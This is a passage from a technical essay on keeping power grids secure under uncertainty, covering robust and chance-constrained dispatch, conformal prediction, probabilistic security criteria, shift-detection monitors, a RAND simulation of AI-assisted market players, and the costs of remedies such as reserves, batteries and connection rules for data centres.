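$$x+\tfrac e2\le100,\qquad 180-x+\tfrac e2\le100.$$

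The cheapest dispatch, $x=100$, becomes insecure as soon as the load exceeds the forecast at all, which happens about half the time.

Robust optimisation requires the limits to hold for every error in a stated uncertainty set. For errors of up to 10 MW either way, $x$ has to lie between 85 and 95 MW, and the cheapest choice costs £150 an hour more than before. For errors of up to 20 MW, only $x=90$ works, and it costs £300 an hour more. If the set includes larger errors, no dispatch meets the limits for all of them. The method needs no probabilities, but the engineer has to choose the set, and the limits must hold for unlikely combinations of errors in it as well as likely ones.

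A chance constraint allows a limit to fail with a stated small probability $\varepsilon$:

$$P\!\left(x+\tfrac e2>100\right)\le\varepsilon.$$

If the errors follow a bell curve, $\varepsilon=5\%$ gives $x\le95.9$ MW and costs an extra £123 an hour, while $\varepsilon=1\%$ gives $x\le94.2$ MW and costs an extra £174. These figures depend heavily on the assumed distribution. An engineer who knows only the average and standard deviation has to allow for the worst distribution that fits them, which requires a margin of $\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$ standard deviations, or about 4.4 at $\varepsilon=5\%$. Generator 1 would then have to stay below 89.1 MW and above 90.9 MW, which is impossible.

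The guarantee also weakens quickly when conditions change. If a storm doubles the standard deviation to 10 MW, the dispatch designed to be insecure 5 per cent of the time is insecure about a fifth of the time. The optimisation still uses the old value, so its results don't show the increase.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes its bound from past errors and does not need a curve. The engineer sorts $n$ past errors from smallest to largest and uses the one at position

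$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil.$$

With 99 past errors and $\varepsilon=5\%$, the bound is the 95th smallest error. The next error exceeds it with a probability of at most 5 per cent, whatever the distribution. The bound can then define the uncertainty set in a robust dispatch.

The proof requires past and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It also guarantees coverage only on average across days. A 95 per cent bound can fail on 18 days a year and still meet its target, so in a year with 15 stormy days it could fail on all of them. Grouping days by weather helps if there are enough stormy days to form a group.

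The events above are a rough test of coverage when conditions shift, and coverage was poor. In Texas, a set that assumed each unit was available above its stated design temperature would have missed 81 per cent of the freeze-related outages. In Virginia, a bound based on the sudden losses of July 2024 and February 2025, about 1,500 MW each, would have been two and a half times too low for July 2026. Data centres had kept growing in the meantime, so past and new faults were not exchangeable. The 2026 study of audited outage screening similarly found in simulation that quick risk scores became unreliable on a stressed grid.

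Adaptive versions of the method widen the interval after each miss and narrow it after a run of successes. Over a long period, the share of misses approaches the target even if conditions drift. This is useful for demand forecasts, which the operator can score every quarter-hour. It offers little protection against the first freeze or the first time many data centres disconnect at once, because the interval widens only afterwards. The German operators also reacted after the event when, following the third shortfall, they brought forward a planned increase in reserves to 29 June 2019, adding about 1 GW of the slower kind.

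### Security criteria based on probability

The N-1 criterion gives every listed failure the same weight and unlisted combinations none. A probabilistic criterion weighs each failure by its probability $p_c$ and the damage $L_c$ it would do under dispatch $g$, and limits or minimises the total:

$$R(g)=\sum_{c}p_c\,L_c(g).$$

In the three-bus grid, the N-1 dispatch costs £2,400 an hour more than the ordinary one. Suppose that under the ordinary dispatch, losing line 1-3 would cut off the whole 180 MW load for two hours, and that lost supply costs customers £10,000 per megawatt-hour. The outage would then cost them £3.6 million. If the line fails once in 20,000 hours, the expected damage is £180 an hour, so the N-1 dispatch costs more than it saves. If an approaching thunderstorm makes a failure 100 times as likely, the expected damage rises to £18,000 an hour and the N-1 dispatch is worth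 the extra £2,400. The break-even point is one failure in 1,500 hours.

This criterion can also include double failures, but their frequency is hard to estimate. Two plants that each fail once a year for unrelated reasons would fail within a second of each other about once in 16 million years. Hornsea 1 and Little Barford did so because both reacted to the same lightning strike. If two plants each have an independent 1 per cent chance of failing to ride through a nearby fault, and ten such faults happen a year, both fail together about once in 1,000 years. A shared design fault could make this far more frequent. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how likely common causes are, and there are few records of them.

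### Monitors that detect a departure from the domain

A monitor can test whether today's loads, network and forecast errors still match the conditions in the proof. For example, a 95 per cent forecast interval should miss the actual value in about 5 of a day's 96 quarter-hours. If errors were independent, 12 or more misses would happen by chance on fewer than one day in 200. The monitor could therefore raise an alarm at 12 misses and hand control to conventional software. Real errors come in runs, so the threshold would have to be higher to keep false alarms as rare.

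The four events would have given very different amounts of warning.

| Event | What a monitor would have had to watch | Warning available |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Temperature forecasts, with plant behaviour in past freezes | Days |
| Northern Virginia | Voltage-dip counters inside data centres | None without the owners' settings |
| Germany | Exchange price against the expected imbalance price | Probably an hour or so |
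| Great Britain | Number of generators with sensitive relays, and stored energy | Hours for the weakness, about a second for the losses |

In all four cases, the useful signal was something other than total demand, the quantity the simplest monitor checks. In Jolotia and Pareek's test, LUMINA failed on a grid that looked familiar by all five measures, which supports the same conclusion.

### RAND's simulations of interacting operators

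Learned controllers can also cause a departure from the domain, because the output of one becomes an input to the others. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) studied this for RAND, a US research organisation, in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*. They modelled a game between generators and load aggregators, which are companies that buy power for groups of consumers. Each player earns its own profit and pays a penalty when total generation and consumption differ.

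At each step, one player chooses a new output or load $a$ with probability

$$\Pr(a)=\frac{e^{T u(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{T u(a')}},$$

where $u$ is the player's payoff and $T$ determines how reliably it picks the best option. Players with AI compare every possible action. Players without it compare only actions close to their current one. The researchers varied the number of AI players from one to twelve on each side and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each setting.

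With one or three AI players on each side, total welfare rose steadily and stayed near its maximum. With six or more, it reached the maximum faster, but a growing share of runs then dropped to a much worse state and remained there. Tapia and colleagues attribute these drops to players with the full menu of moves, who occasionally make a large mistake that the next player often cannot correct. Players restricted to small steps make only small mistakes, which others can correct.

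In its popular account of the study, RAND says that operators without AI struggled to understand the unexpected moves of those with it. This differs slightly from the working paper, in which the players without AI are not confused, since they have accurate payoffs for the options they consider, and they steady the system.

The result deserves caution. RAND has not formally reviewed the paper, and the team could not fully reproduce the earlier model it builds on. When they tried, the drop to the worse state already happened in the original version, where every player has the full menu. The other forms of AI they tried, such as faster decisions and more reliable communication, did not cause the drop. The payoffs do not include line limits, voltages or frequency. In this game, "AI" means a wider menu with the same chance of error per choice, but a company would presumably buy a system that errs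 less.

Limiting AI players to small steps removed the instability, but welfare settled about 60 times further from its approximate maximum of zero than with one AI player on each side. It was still several times closer to zero than in the bad state. The team thinks a somewhat wider limit might do better.

A simpler calculation shows why separate proofs do not add up. Let $x$ be an imbalance on the grid, and let $n$ controllers each correct a share $b$ of it in every step, without knowing about the others. The imbalance changes by

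$$x_{t+1}=(1-nb)\,x_t.$$

With $b=0.5$, one controller halves the imbalance at each step, and two remove it. Three overshoot but still settle. With four, the imbalance swings back and forth forever, and with five it grows by half at each step. Each controller would pass a stability test on its own. A valid proof has to account for how many other controllers there are and how they react, which a grid operator may not know when private companies own them.

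### What the remedies cost

Better equipment and rules can shrink the range of conditions that a proof has to cover. The simplest remedy is to hold more reserve. After the 2019 outage, Britain's operator proposed a "structured" review to weigh higher reserves against their cost, according to Current±'s *National Grid ESO suggests security standards review in final blackout report* (2019). If reserve costs £10 per megawatt per hour, holding 1,500 MW instead of 1,000 MW would cost about £44 million a year. The outage cut off 892 MW of demand for at most 45 minutes, which comes to less than 670 megawatt-hours, or £6.7 million at £10,000 per megawatt-hour. By that measure, the extra reserve would pay for itself only if such outages happened six or seven times a year. But the measure leaves out most of the harm, which included 371 cancelled train services and interrupted water supplies to thousands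 of homes.

Replacing the small generators' sensitive relays could have prevented 500 MW or more of the early losses. That alone might not have been enough, because the two large plants had together lost 1,191 MW once the first gas turbine had shut down, about 190 MW more than the reserve covered. Ofgem recommended reviewing the timetable for replacing the relays and how the operator checks that large plants comply with the rules. It also wanted options for monitoring small generators' output in real time, which would narrow the input domain.

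Batteries suit short shortfalls. Covering 500 MW for half an hour takes 250 MWh of storage, which would cost about £50 million at an assumed £200 per kWh. Covering 20,000 MW for two days, roughly the gap in Texas, takes 960,000 MWh and would cost about £190 billion. Weatherproofing plants and gas facilities is the sensible remedy for a shortfall of that size, and the federal investigators recommended making it mandatory. More than 20 Texas plants had no winter plan.

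Cutting demand is another option. In RAND's model of a very cold week in Europe, software that automatically adjusts heating and cooling in large buildings more than doubled energy reserves and lowered average costs by about 10 per cent. Software that moved demand to cheaper hours improved reserves but hardly changed prices. Real gains would depend on the building software working in the same extreme weather that disables power plants.

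Operators can also design a grid to split into islands that run on their own. Each island has fewer loads and outages, so a verifier has less to check, and a collapse in one need not spread. However, islands need more reserve in total. Five islands that each contain a 1 GW plant need 5 GW of reserve, while the connected grid needs 1 GW. Islands also cannot supply one another. Texas, which has only small links to its neighbours, could import little power in 2021, while Germany drew on imports in 2019. Keeping the grid connected normally and splitting it only in an emergency avoids most of these drawbacks, provided each part has enough generation at the moment of the split.

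For large loads, connection rules are probably the cheapest remedy. NERC advises utilities to require models of how large customers respond to faults, to study how much load a fault could remove, and to account for that when programming automatic reconnection. It also recommends limiting how fast the load comes back, since suddenly regaining 1,500 MW can be as disruptive as losing it. Data-centre owners would bear some of the cost, because equipment that stays connected through a voltage dip is more exposed to it. Utilities would otherwise pay for more plants that can reduce their output quickly. Reducing output is harder at night, when many generators are already at their minimum, as POWER Magazine points out.

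These rules are only now becoming binding. PJM said after the July 2026 event that data centres should not disconnect for a normally cleared fault, but NERC's reliability standards do not yet apply to them. On 16 July 2026, six days before the event, FERC ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by 31 December. According to PJM, that set will not specify how deep a voltage dip data centres must ride through, and NERC should add this in 2027. Until then, an operator who wants a proof to cover such a loss has to estimate its size and add it to the contingency list.
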